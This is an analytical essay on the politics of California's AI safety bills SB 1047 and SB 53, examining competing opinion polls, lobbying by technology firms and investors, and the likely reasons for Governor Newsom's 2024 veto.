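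Newsom heard the disagreement firsthand at a conference in mid-September, when he listened backstage to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign the bill. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, he recalled the exchange as "'absolutely,' 'absolutely not' and back and forth". He added that the bill had "divided so many folks" and that his decision might depend on how persuasive the last person on the call was. If he was serious, a private conversation could have mattered more than any of the letters.

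Newsom was already leaning towards a veto before the Hollywood letter. On stage at the same conference, he worried about a "chilling effect" on open source and asked which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, according to The Verge. Li and the university researchers had raised both concerns, but so had investors, companies and members of Congress, so his remarks don't show that the academics persuaded him.

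When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he had enlisted experts, including Li, to help the state develop rules for AI. The disagreement among experts may have led him to commission more study, though this is an inference from the timing. It is plausible because a governor faced with famous scientists who contradict each other can ask for a report without deciding who is right. That made the disagreement more useful to opponents, who only needed a delay, than to supporters, who needed him to sign the bill. But he may have decided on the veto for other reasons and then wanted experts to make it look less like a favour to the industry.

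The supporters may still have influenced how Newsom explained his veto. In a statement published in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Wiener welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them. Public warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the companies' own employees probably made it harder for Newsom to call those risks imaginary, though he might have taken the same position without them.

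## The competing opinion polls and whether they mattered

Both sides of the SB 1047 debate published polls that seemed to show the public agreed with them. In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey in which 28% of likely voters supported the bill. The same month, a group that favours AI regulation reported 70% support. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from what the pollsters told people before asking them.

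### The polls on SB 1047

The bill's supporters ran the first poll. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which polled 800 likely voters by phone and online in May.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, then ran a series of online polls, starting in July with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI openly wants to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act on the results, so its polls were a form of outside pressure as well as research.

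The opponents' poll came from the firm Bold Decision, whose partner Adam Rosenblatt (2024) reported it in a memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the questions.

Opponents also dismissed the supporters' polls as biased, so in September AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, agreed on a set of questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The same week, Economic Security Project Action, another supporter of the bill, published a national poll in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

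| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | What respondents heard about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | Companies must "test for safety risks before releasing" powerful systems | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | "Safety tests" and liability for "catastrophic harm", then arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
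| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | – | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Promoted by the Chamber; Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | A "new California state regulatory agency" and fines for "small startup companies" | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | – | The same opening sentence as in July | 70% | – |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | 1,136 voters nationwide | Whether Newsom should sign | 80% | – |
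| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | "Safety protocols", audits and "a new state board", then arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

A dash means that the pollster's release or the news report doesn't give the detail.

Support seems to climb over the summer, but the main change was that fewer people said they were unsure. Opposition rose almost as much as support between AIPI's first two polls, so supporters led by 39 points in July and 40 in early August. They led by 37 in the September poll with Ball. It is therefore doubtful that the rise in support was a trend, as Lovely (2024) took it to be in *Californians Want Controls on AI*.

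### How the wording moved the answer

The May poll and the Chamber's poll show how much the description of a bill can affect people's answers. David Binder Research told respondents that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before releasing them. If a test showed that a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it didn't. This was a fair account of the bill's main idea, but it left out the costs, the opponents' arguments and the new state office that the bill would have created at that time.

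Respondents to the Chamber's poll first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and said how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and make small startups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they ignored "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people said the bill would drive companies and jobs out of the state. The question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophe.

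Some of this had a basis in the bill. It still included the Frontier Model Division while Bold Decision was interviewing people, though Wiener removed the division three days later, before the Chamber used the poll to influence the floor votes. The bill also allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars, but for breaking the law's requirements rather than for disobeying officials. A small startup was very unlikely to face such a fine because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

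Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener called the poll a "push poll" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The question was heavily loaded, though the poll was not strictly a push poll, which is a mass calling campaign disguised as a survey. Despite the loaded wording, the poll did not find a majority against the bill.

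Support was 49 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the May one. The "neutral" option, which 26% of the Chamber's respondents chose, explains only a little of the gap. Among respondents who took a side, 38% supported the bill in the Chamber's poll, compared with 75% in AIPI's July poll and 71% in the poll written with Ball.

AIPI's July poll is a cleaner test because the same people answered questions about different parts of the bill on the same day. Safety measures to prevent "hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety" had 74% in favour and 5% against. When AIPI asked about creating a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance, support fell to 53% and opposition rose to 13%, with the rest unsure. The 21-point drop suggests many people liked the bill's purpose more than the office meant to enforce it. Among Republicans, support fell from 66% to 36%.

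Ball's version tested whether mentioning bureaucracy was enough to turn respondents against the bill. It listed audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of those polled, 62% still supported the bill. The Chamber's result apparently depended on leaving out the reason for the bill and presenting small companies as its targets.

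The supporters' lead shrank as the September respondents heard more. After a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When AIPI also named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. A well-funded campaign might have narrowed the lead further, but this is a guess, because nobody ran one among ordinary voters.

AIPI's wording wasn't always fair either. AIPI's *Poll*, the release on its early August survey, reported that 17% agreed with "Anthropic's proposed framework" of holding companies liable only after a catastrophe. But Anthropic had proposed letting the state act earlier against companies that lied about their safety protocols or ignored them. Many of the 69% who wanted enforcement before harm might have found that proposal acceptable.

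### What a poll can show about an unfamiliar bill

Most Californians had probably never heard of SB 1047, and poll respondents judged a description they had just read. In the Chamber's poll, 87% had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently, but neither the Chamber's published questions nor AIPI's July questionnaire asked whether people knew of the bill.

Respondents were less firm when AIPI asked what politicians should do. In July, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their state legislator to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. 52% said Newsom should sign it, and 14% said he should veto it. In the national YouGov poll two months later, 80% said he should sign. The gap is so large that the two polls probably differed in their questions as well as their audiences.

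The polls on whether Washington or Sacramento should regulate AI show the same problem. Rosenblatt reported that likely voters preferred federal to state regulation by 51% to 25%. When Ball and Colson asked whether California should take the lead if Congress didn't act, 47% said yes and 34% wanted only federal regulation. In a national poll of 1,022 voters, described in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73% wanted both federal and state regulation. These results are compatible, since many people may think AI is a national matter and still want their state to act when Congress doesn't.

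Such polls are more informative about general attitudes, especially when different pollsters get similar answers. In the May poll, 66% of respondents did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety, and large majorities favoured testing in every poll that asked about it. The results also roughly predict how voters would react to each side's advertising. They are much less informative about whether people wanted a 72-hour reporting deadline or a particular standard of care.

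AIPI also reported, in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, that 64% of respondents who worked in technology supported the bill and 17% opposed it. A sample of 1,000 can't have included many tech workers, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the result is more consistent with the employees' letters than with the idea that the whole industry opposed the bill.

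### Polls around SB 53

The best-known number from the SB 53 debate comes from TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), which found that 70% of respondents wanted strong laws "to make AI fair" and thought voluntary rules didn't go far enough. TechEquity, which campaigns for economic justice in the technology sector, surveyed 1,400 California adults online between 29 April and 8 May 2025. The MacArthur Foundation supported the survey, and the pollsters included Lake Research Partners.

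The nonprofit news outlet San Francisco Public Press contrasted this figure with the weakened final text of SB 53. But the survey can't show that Californians objected to the weakening, because TechEquity conducted it months before the last amendments and asked about fairness, which SB 53 hardly deals with. Respondents worried most about deepfakes (64%), disinformation (59%) and privacy (58%), while only 34% worried that AI might take control of nuclear weapons. Most (59%) also distrusted the state to control AI, and slightly more distrusted the federal government.

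A survey by the Carnegie Endowment's California programme covered the bill's contents more closely. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports on a YouGov poll of 1,601 adults, conducted between 27 June and 24 July 2025. Carnegie was not campaigning for the bill, though its scholars had contributed to the report by Newsom's expert group.

The survey found that 77% wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. A state policy to protect whistleblowers at technology companies had 79% support, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Both ideas resemble parts of SB 53. Support for CalCompute was lower, at 45%.

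Yet only 38% listed AI's help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries about the technology, compared with 56% for loss of human control and 72% for privacy. So most Californians backed the kind of rule that SB 53 contained, but many of them were worried about other problems. Ball made this point about the bill, telling Transformer he doubted the average American would trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk".

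Carnegie published its poll numbers on 9 October 2025, ten days after Newsom signed SB 53, so they could not have done much to persuade him.

### Support without salience

Support is whether people say they like a bill when asked, and salience is how much they care about it when they vote. A politician can safely ignore a very popular policy if hardly anyone would change their vote over it.

AI had little salience for voters in 2024. Even AIPI, which had an interest in saying otherwise, called it "less salient as a political issue than other topics". In its July poll, AIPI asked people how their representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. It would make no difference to 47%, while 38% said they would be more likely to vote for the legislator and 16% more likely to vote against. Those answers probably exaggerate the effect, because respondents had just spent several minutes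 answering questions about AI and could say the issue mattered without having to act on it.

A poll of Latino voters by the Latino Community Foundation (2024) shows the difference between supporting a bill and considering its subject a top issue. Economic Security Project Action cited the poll for 75% support for SB 1047, a result from question 34. But when asked about the top issues facing the country, respondents overwhelmingly named the cost of living, housing, and jobs and the economy. About 57% listed the cost of living as a top concern in choosing a candidate, according to KALW's *Bay Area based Latino Community Foundation polls Latino voters statewide* (2024).

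Some people did care enough to act. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition. Those numbers are large for a technical bill but tiny in a state with more than 20 million registered voters. Organised groups had also mobilised the callers, so a governor's staff might discount the calls.

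The bill's opponents were fewer but had stronger reasons to care. An investor with money in several AI companies would remember the decision for years and could reward or punish a politician through donations. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* explains the veto largely this way, arguing that rich opponents with old ties to Newsom had built political influence over decades, while the AI safety movement was new. The account comes from disappointed supporters of the bill, but it explains how a governor could reject a bill with majority support and expect little trouble.

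### Did politicians respond to the polls?

Both camps clearly thought polls were worth paying for. The Chamber promoted its survey just before the floor votes, and Wiener attacked it. After the veto, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill, said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that the "vast majority of Californians" wanted their leaders to prioritise AI safety.

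Legislators who changed position because of a poll are much harder to find. The August amendments are the best available test of the polls' influence. On 4 and 5 August, AIPI asked voters about changes that Anthropic wanted. Voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division (56% to 16%), opposed letting companies redact their public safety protocols (51% to 25%), and preferred enforcement before any harm occurred (69% to 17%).

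Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate". Ten days later, Wiener's amendments went largely against the majority on all three points. He kept broad whistleblower protections, which 69% had also favoured, but overall the text moved towards a company's private proposal. Wiener may have thought, probably correctly, that the public would barely notice these details.

Newsom didn't mention polls in the pre-veto remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" of interest. At a Salesforce conference in September, he said he wanted to maintain California's dominance but also felt responsible for addressing "more extreme concerns". He couldn't run for governor again, so California voters had no direct way to punish him, although he would need their votes in a presidential primary.

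The veto shows that majority support did not decide the outcome, but public opinion may still have limited which outcomes politicians considered acceptable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told KQED in 2024 that neither voters nor legislators would again accept having no rules at all, and that she thought the industry understood this. On this view, Newsom could reject SB 1047 but could not easily say that AI needed no rules.

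Newsom's actions are consistent with this. He announced the expert group on the day of the veto, promised to work with the legislature and signed a lighter bill a year later. Before he signed, Transformer listed Democratic voters' distrust of AI companies among the reasons he might, since taking on big technology companies could help him in a presidential campaign. When he signed, his office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would help "build public trust". But scientists, unions and legislators were also pressing him for some kind of law, and he may have believed one was needed.

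Even if public opinion set limits, they were very wide. AIPI's August poll found 80% support for liability for catastrophic harm, but SB 53 dropped it. Majorities supported almost every safety measure pollsters asked about, from published plans to emergency shutdowns. Opinion could therefore make doing nothing look bad, but it gave Newsom little reason to choose a strict law over a mild one. That choice was left to people who followed the details, most of whom worked for companies, advocacy groups or the state.

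### Had voters begun to care more by 2026?

Concern about AI was high by the autumn of 2026, after the OpenAI agent incident had brought it more public attention. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A week later, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In TechEquity's survey the year before, 48% of Californians said it was advancing too fast. The last two polls covered different populations, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

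Chapman University's annual survey of fears had similar results. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that more people were afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who fear AI also treat it as an important election issue. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But in an April survey of senior congressional staffers, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The staffers may have been slow to notice a shift in public opinion, but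 their impressions still matter because they advise the people who vote on bills.

Both findings can be true, since an issue can overtake abortion and still rank far below prices. In July, the Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and economic issues led by a wide margin (*As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center*, 2026). The economy also ranked first in NBC's November exit polls, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026).

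The clearest sign that AI could affect votes was opposition to data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed them in their own communities. But a person can object to a data center because of noise or electricity bills without having any opinion on frontier models.

One local poll did ask about laws like SB 53. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) surveyed the Southern California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, in May 2026 and reported that a majority opposed his efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic AI risks. The advocacy group was campaigning against Obernolte's AI agenda, so its figures deserve the same caution as the 2024 figures. But the group evidently thought a Republican might now worry about losing votes over AI safety, which few people would have argued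 when Newsom was deciding on SB 1047.

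## Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline to act on it. He objected that the bill targeted AI models based on their size rather than the risks they posed. Many supporters of the bill thought this was an excuse and blamed lobbyists, donors or his ambitions for higher office. His remarks that month show he worried about harming California's AI industry. It is much harder to tell where that worry came from, or whether he would have vetoed the bill without the pressure.

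### A month of lobbying

Opponents were already asking Newsom for a veto when the legislature was still considering the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a coalition's letter to him on 28 August, the day the Assembly voted. The signers included two local employers' groups, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. NVCA (2024), the national association of venture capital firms, also asked him for a veto on 12 September, reminding him that its members invest money from pension funds and endowments in risky young companies. Meta hosted events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill, according to National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

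Supporters also pressed Newsom with letters and phone calls. On 17 September, Wiener held an online press conference at which women's groups, youth groups and doctors urged Newsom to sign. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that industry insiders on both sides lobbied the governor's office heavily.

The same day, Newsom spoke on stage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, the software company's annual San Francisco conference. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) has the fullest account. Newsom said he had 38 AI bills on his desk and wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness". He found this difficult with SB 1047 because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", a remark that Fortune (2024) repeated two days later. He also wanted to distinguish demonstrable risks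 from hypothetical ones, saying "I can't solve for everything" and asking "What can we solve for?"

Newsom called some of the other AI bills "more surgical", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), and signed five of them that day. He said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

Newsom sounded less alarmed about SB 1047 than many of its opponents. According to TechCrunch, he suggested that people had probably exaggerated how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He worried more about the effect of signing several wrong bills over a few years. That concern calls for care with every AI bill and doesn't explain why SB 1047 was a wrong one.

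TechCrunch noted that Newsom may have been tailoring his remarks to an audience of technology workers. But he used much the same language about innovation and demonstrable risks in his veto message to the state Senate. He had still not announced a decision on 24 September, when *Regulating the Future* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the outcome unclear.

### The veto message, argument by argument

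In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that "bad actors" should face severe consequences. He also rejected one of the main arguments of OpenAI and the congressional Democrats, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

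In his veto message, Newsom objected to what the bill covered and what evidence it rested on. He did not mention open-source models, although he had named them at Dreamforce as his particular worry. He also did not mention audits or liability, although the industry had complained about liability all summer.

Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models, which fell below SB 1047's thresholds, might prove "equally or even more dangerous". This is plausible, since a fairly small model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen. But that risk is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the largest ones without binding safety rules as well.

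Almost nobody in the debate seems to have wanted small models covered, either. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies, and that supporters had gladly given them. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a more comprehensive bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. Both are disappointed supporters, but they are probably right, because without a size threshold the bill would have covered the startups and academics Newsom said he wanted to protect.

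A more charitable reading is that Newsom wanted a law based on what a model can do, which would leave large but harmless models alone. SB 1047 had contained something like this until the Assembly privacy committee deleted the exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe, so his criticism fits the final text better than the original. But even a law based on capabilities would need a way to decide which developers must test their models, and model size is a simple criterion that SB 53 also uses.

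Newsom wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

This makes the bill sound more intrusive than it was. A shop that used a covered model to sort customers' emails would have had no duties under SB 1047, and the developer would have had none specific to sorting emails. The developer would have had to test the model for its ability to cause critical harm, whatever its customers did with it.

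Newsom was right that many harms depend on the setting in which a model is used. One of Astral Codex Ten's sources interpreted him as meaning that if OpenAI trains a model and a law firm adapts it for paralegal work, the law firm should bear most of the responsibility. That approach would make sense for bad legal advice but would be useless against terrorists.

Laws on the use of AI weren't necessarily easier to pass. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had a bill that year against discrimination by AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied on it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. She withdrew the bill after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, so it never reached Newsom.

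Newsom feared that a law limited to the largest models would give the public a false sense that the technology was under control. He offered no evidence for this, and any partial law could have the same effect. On the day of the veto, his office advertised the other AI bills he had signed as the most comprehensive package in the nation. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, replied that someone who had "just crawled out from under a rock" might read this and think the future was safe.

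Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, gave a better reason to think the bill might reassure people too much. He told KQED that Wiener's amendments had weakened it and that its value was mostly symbolic. He still regretted the veto and thought Silicon Valley would take it to mean that nobody would make it fix the chaos it caused. Wiener said the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was a slight overstatement, since ordinary liability law still applied, but no California law required a frontier developer to test its models for catastrophic risks.

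**Lack of empirical analysis.** Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He apparently meant a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised this part of the veto message and said regulation should rest on evidence.

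In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI experts had helped to write it. This was a weak answer, since experts had also opposed the bill and he did not point to an analysis of the kind Newsom wanted.

Much of the evidence Newsom wanted was inside the companies. SB 1047 would have made them run tests, publish their safety protocols and report incidents, so vetoing it to wait for better evidence meant giving up one way of collecting it. Newsom mentioned other sources, including the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, but these relied on companies' cooperation. Still, a law could have required the reports without the liability, so the need for evidence is a good argument for some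 law on frontier models, but not necessarily for SB 1047.

Newsom also complained that the bill was not adaptable enough to keep pace with the technology. He had a point about the $100 million threshold, which was fixed, but the state could revise the computing threshold. NetChoice and its allies had attacked that power in their veto request because the bill's guidance on how to use it was ambiguous.

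According to Wiener's summary of the veto message, Newsom argued that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true, because a law can burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But if Newsom believed this, he could have asked for a different bill.

### Why were there no amendments from the governor?

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office as the bill went through the legislature. In his response to the veto, he wrote that he would have welcomed the criticisms "when there was time to make changes".

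The weekend he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a union-backed bill that would have required human operators in heavy self-driving trucks. He said he had offered several amendments that the bill's backers had not accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times. He made no such claim in his SB 1047 veto message.

Newsom could also have threatened a veto openly. Pluribus News reported that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had effectively killed an AI bill that year by doing so, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had reluctantly signed one. All three governors were Democrats on good terms with the technology industry.

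Newsom's silence weakens the idea that he objected mainly to the bill's design, because he could have sought changes. But he may not have studied the bill closely until it reached him, along with hundreds of others. Or he may have thought that no amendment could fix it, in which case bargaining would have committed him to signing something he disliked. Wiener's account also gives only one side, and the governor's staff could have talked to legislative leaders without telling Wiener.

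### Who had access to Newsom

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to Michigan Public (2024). The Associated Press reported in KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* that many AI developers and large technology companies had spent the year lobbying the governor and legislators alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. A filmmaker who interviewed people on both sides wrote in *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* that, among the cloud companies, Amazon worried about the identity checks on customers but Microsoft did not oppose the bill.

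Andreessen Horowitz also hired Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. Transformer called him a Newsom confidant, and Lovely's *Lies and deception* described the firm's lobbyist as one of the governor's closest advisers. Transformer and Lovely were both hostile to the firm. The hiring suggests that Andreessen Horowitz wanted private access to Newsom, but it doesn't show what Kinney told him or whether it made a difference.

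The firm may also have influenced him through its public campaign. Lovely listed several misleading claims from the campaign, including that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes. The bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty. If claims like this reached Newsom and he believed them, his doubts were sincere even though they resulted from lobbying.

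Supporters of the bill blame Ron Conway more often than any other individual. Capitol Weekly ranked him 80th on its list of influential people in Sacramento and described him as someone Newsom "listens to on all things tech", though he seldom visits the Capitol. In 2021 he gave $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall and helped organise other technology donors, according to Astral Codex Ten. He also had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company.

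The evidence that Conway lobbied Newsom on SB 1047 is weaker. Transformer reported the lobbying and added that he seemed to threaten Wiener's career. Astral Codex Ten said that he "apparently" lobbied against the bill and referred readers to Politico. Neither writer claimed to have witnessed any of this, and Astral Codex Ten admitted that it couldn't fully explain why Conway would care so much. A financial motive isn't obvious, because he had invested in Anthropic, which had given the bill partial support.

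Newsom had many other friends in the industry. Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the recall. Through these ties, he could hear the industry's opinions without anyone registering as a lobbyist. But he also had donors and friends in Hollywood, where many people wanted him to sign the bill.

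Critics who blame private influence, including people inside the campaign for the bill, disagree about whose influence mattered most. Astral Codex Ten puts Conway first among the people Newsom owed favours. The Guardian commentary says the "death knell" probably came from Pelosi.

### What companies spent on lobbying

Companies report their lobbying spending to the state. The total reached a record of about $540 million in 2024, over 10% more than in 2023, by CalMatters' count. The reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but don't divide the spending among them.

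Total spending can be a misleading measure of a company's campaign against SB 1047. Google spent $10.7 million from July to September, when the legislature passed the bill and Newsom was considering it, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. But CalMatters found that $7 million of this went to a computer industry association and $2.75 million to a taxpayers' association, both of which ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology companies pay for news. That leaves about $950,000 for everything else, including more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies.

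| Company | Period in 2024 | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta together | January–June | nearly $800,000 |
| Google | July–September | $10.7 million |
| Amazon | July–September | over $918,000 |
| Meta | July–September | nearly $366,000 |
| OpenAI | Whole year | nearly $140,000 |

Amazon and Meta would also have had to pay under the news bills, so their figures have the same problem. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) says that Google spent its 2024 money to defeat AI regulation and a journalism bill. This is true, but it doesn't show how unequal the two efforts were. According to the same analysis, Andreessen Horowitz spent a record $300,000 on state lobbying in 2025, so it must have spent less in 2024.

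Money is also a poor measure of access, because a phone call from an old friend of the governor may cost nothing. Anthropic first reported lobbying expenses in California in 2025, a year after it obtained more changes to SB 1047 than any other company.

Wiener doubted that Google had lobbied very hard against his bill inside the Capitol. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told CalMatters, adding that Google's campaign was more visible online. He was better placed to judge lobbying in the legislature than in Newsom's office, but his remark suggests that even the largest companies relied heavily on outside pressure.

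Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, after the legislature had passed SB 1047. Newsom received none of it. The money may have bought goodwill for later, but it cannot explain the votes on the bill.

### The AI bills that Newsom signed

The governor's office presented the veto with a list of AI bills Newsom had approved in the previous 30 days. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) gives the number as 17 but lists 18.

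Half of these bills deal with deepfakes or digital copies of people. Four concern sexual images, three concern elections, and two protect performers and others from unauthorised copies. Two more regulate health care, and one of these limits how insurers may use AI to decide which treatments to cover. The rest include bills on schools, privacy and the state's own use of AI.

Only two entries put new duties mainly on the developers of AI systems. AB 2013 requires them to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires them to mark the content their systems generate and offer tools to detect it. SB 896 requires the state's emergency office, not companies, to study how AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that might cause mass casualties.

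*Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded from Newsom's veto message that he wanted to address specific, known risks, and asked whether he was serious or just paying lip service. The bills he signed suggest that he was fairly serious, because they follow the approach he praised in the message and address particular uses and harms already observed. They also make it hard to argue that he rejected AI regulation in general.

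Astral Codex Ten had a more cynical view, that Newsom signed less important bills to look strong on AI after giving the industry the veto it wanted. The list of bills he signed fits this view too. After the veto, OpenAI said it looked forward to working with Newsom on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Many bills he had just signed covered these subjects, and none of them threatened frontier developers with the kind of liability in SB 1047. But legislators had written and passed the bills for their own reasons, so Newsom didn't design the package.

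### Which explanation fits best?

Newsom's long-standing attitude to technology makes it believable that he had sincere policy doubts about SB 1047. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he called government's slowness to adopt new technology a big problem, and in 2023 he vetoed an earlier version of the self-driving truck bill. The documentary maker met many startup founders at a party celebrating the SB 1047 veto and found that they were genuinely worried about open-source AI. Newsom could have shared their concern. If he did, it is odd that he left it out of his veto message and relied on the less convincing complaint that the bill ignored small models.

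**The state's economy** is a better-supported explanation. At Dreamforce, Newsom talked about California's dominance, and near the beginning of his veto message he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because the governor "really has an eye on the overall state economy". His colleague Todd O'Boyle told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for California's social safety net. A governor can work this out without a lobbyist's help, and the industry benefits whether or not it asks for anything, which is the kind of structural power that Dür describes. However, concern for the economy is also a respectable reason for a politician to give in public, so Newsom would probably have mentioned it whatever his other motives were.

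**Donors and personal ties** cannot explain Newsom's whole record. In the same month as the veto, he signed a bill limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. When NetChoice sued to block an earlier children's privacy law, he complained directly to technology executives. So he was willing to anger the industry, at least over laws to protect children. His friends may have influenced him indirectly, by shaping what he believed about a bill he found hard to judge. Lorena Gonzalez, a former legislator who now leads the state's labour federation, said his favourite word was "innovation".

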